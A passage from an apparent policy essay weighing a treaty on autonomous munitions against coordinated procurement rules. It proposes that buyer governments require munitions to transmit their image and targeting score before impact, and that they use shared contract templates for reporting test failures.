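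Such a treaty could contain everything in 39(c), with "shall" in place of "should", because the states most opposed to it would not take part in the negotiations. Their absence is also the main argument against the treaty. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stay out, Japan would take on duties while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. A protocol under the CCW would have the same weakness, since it would bind only the states that join it.

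The objection is weaker where weapons are bought and sold. If forty governments agreed to buy only munitions that transmit their image and score before impact, a company in a country outside the treaty would have to add the transmitter or lose those customers. The governments could do this without a treaty, so no consensus rule would block them. With a shared contract template that defined failure and reported test results in the same way, the invented buyer could have seen which of its two bidders made fewer dangerous mistakes. Somebody would have to write the template, and the buyers would have to be willing to pay a little more.
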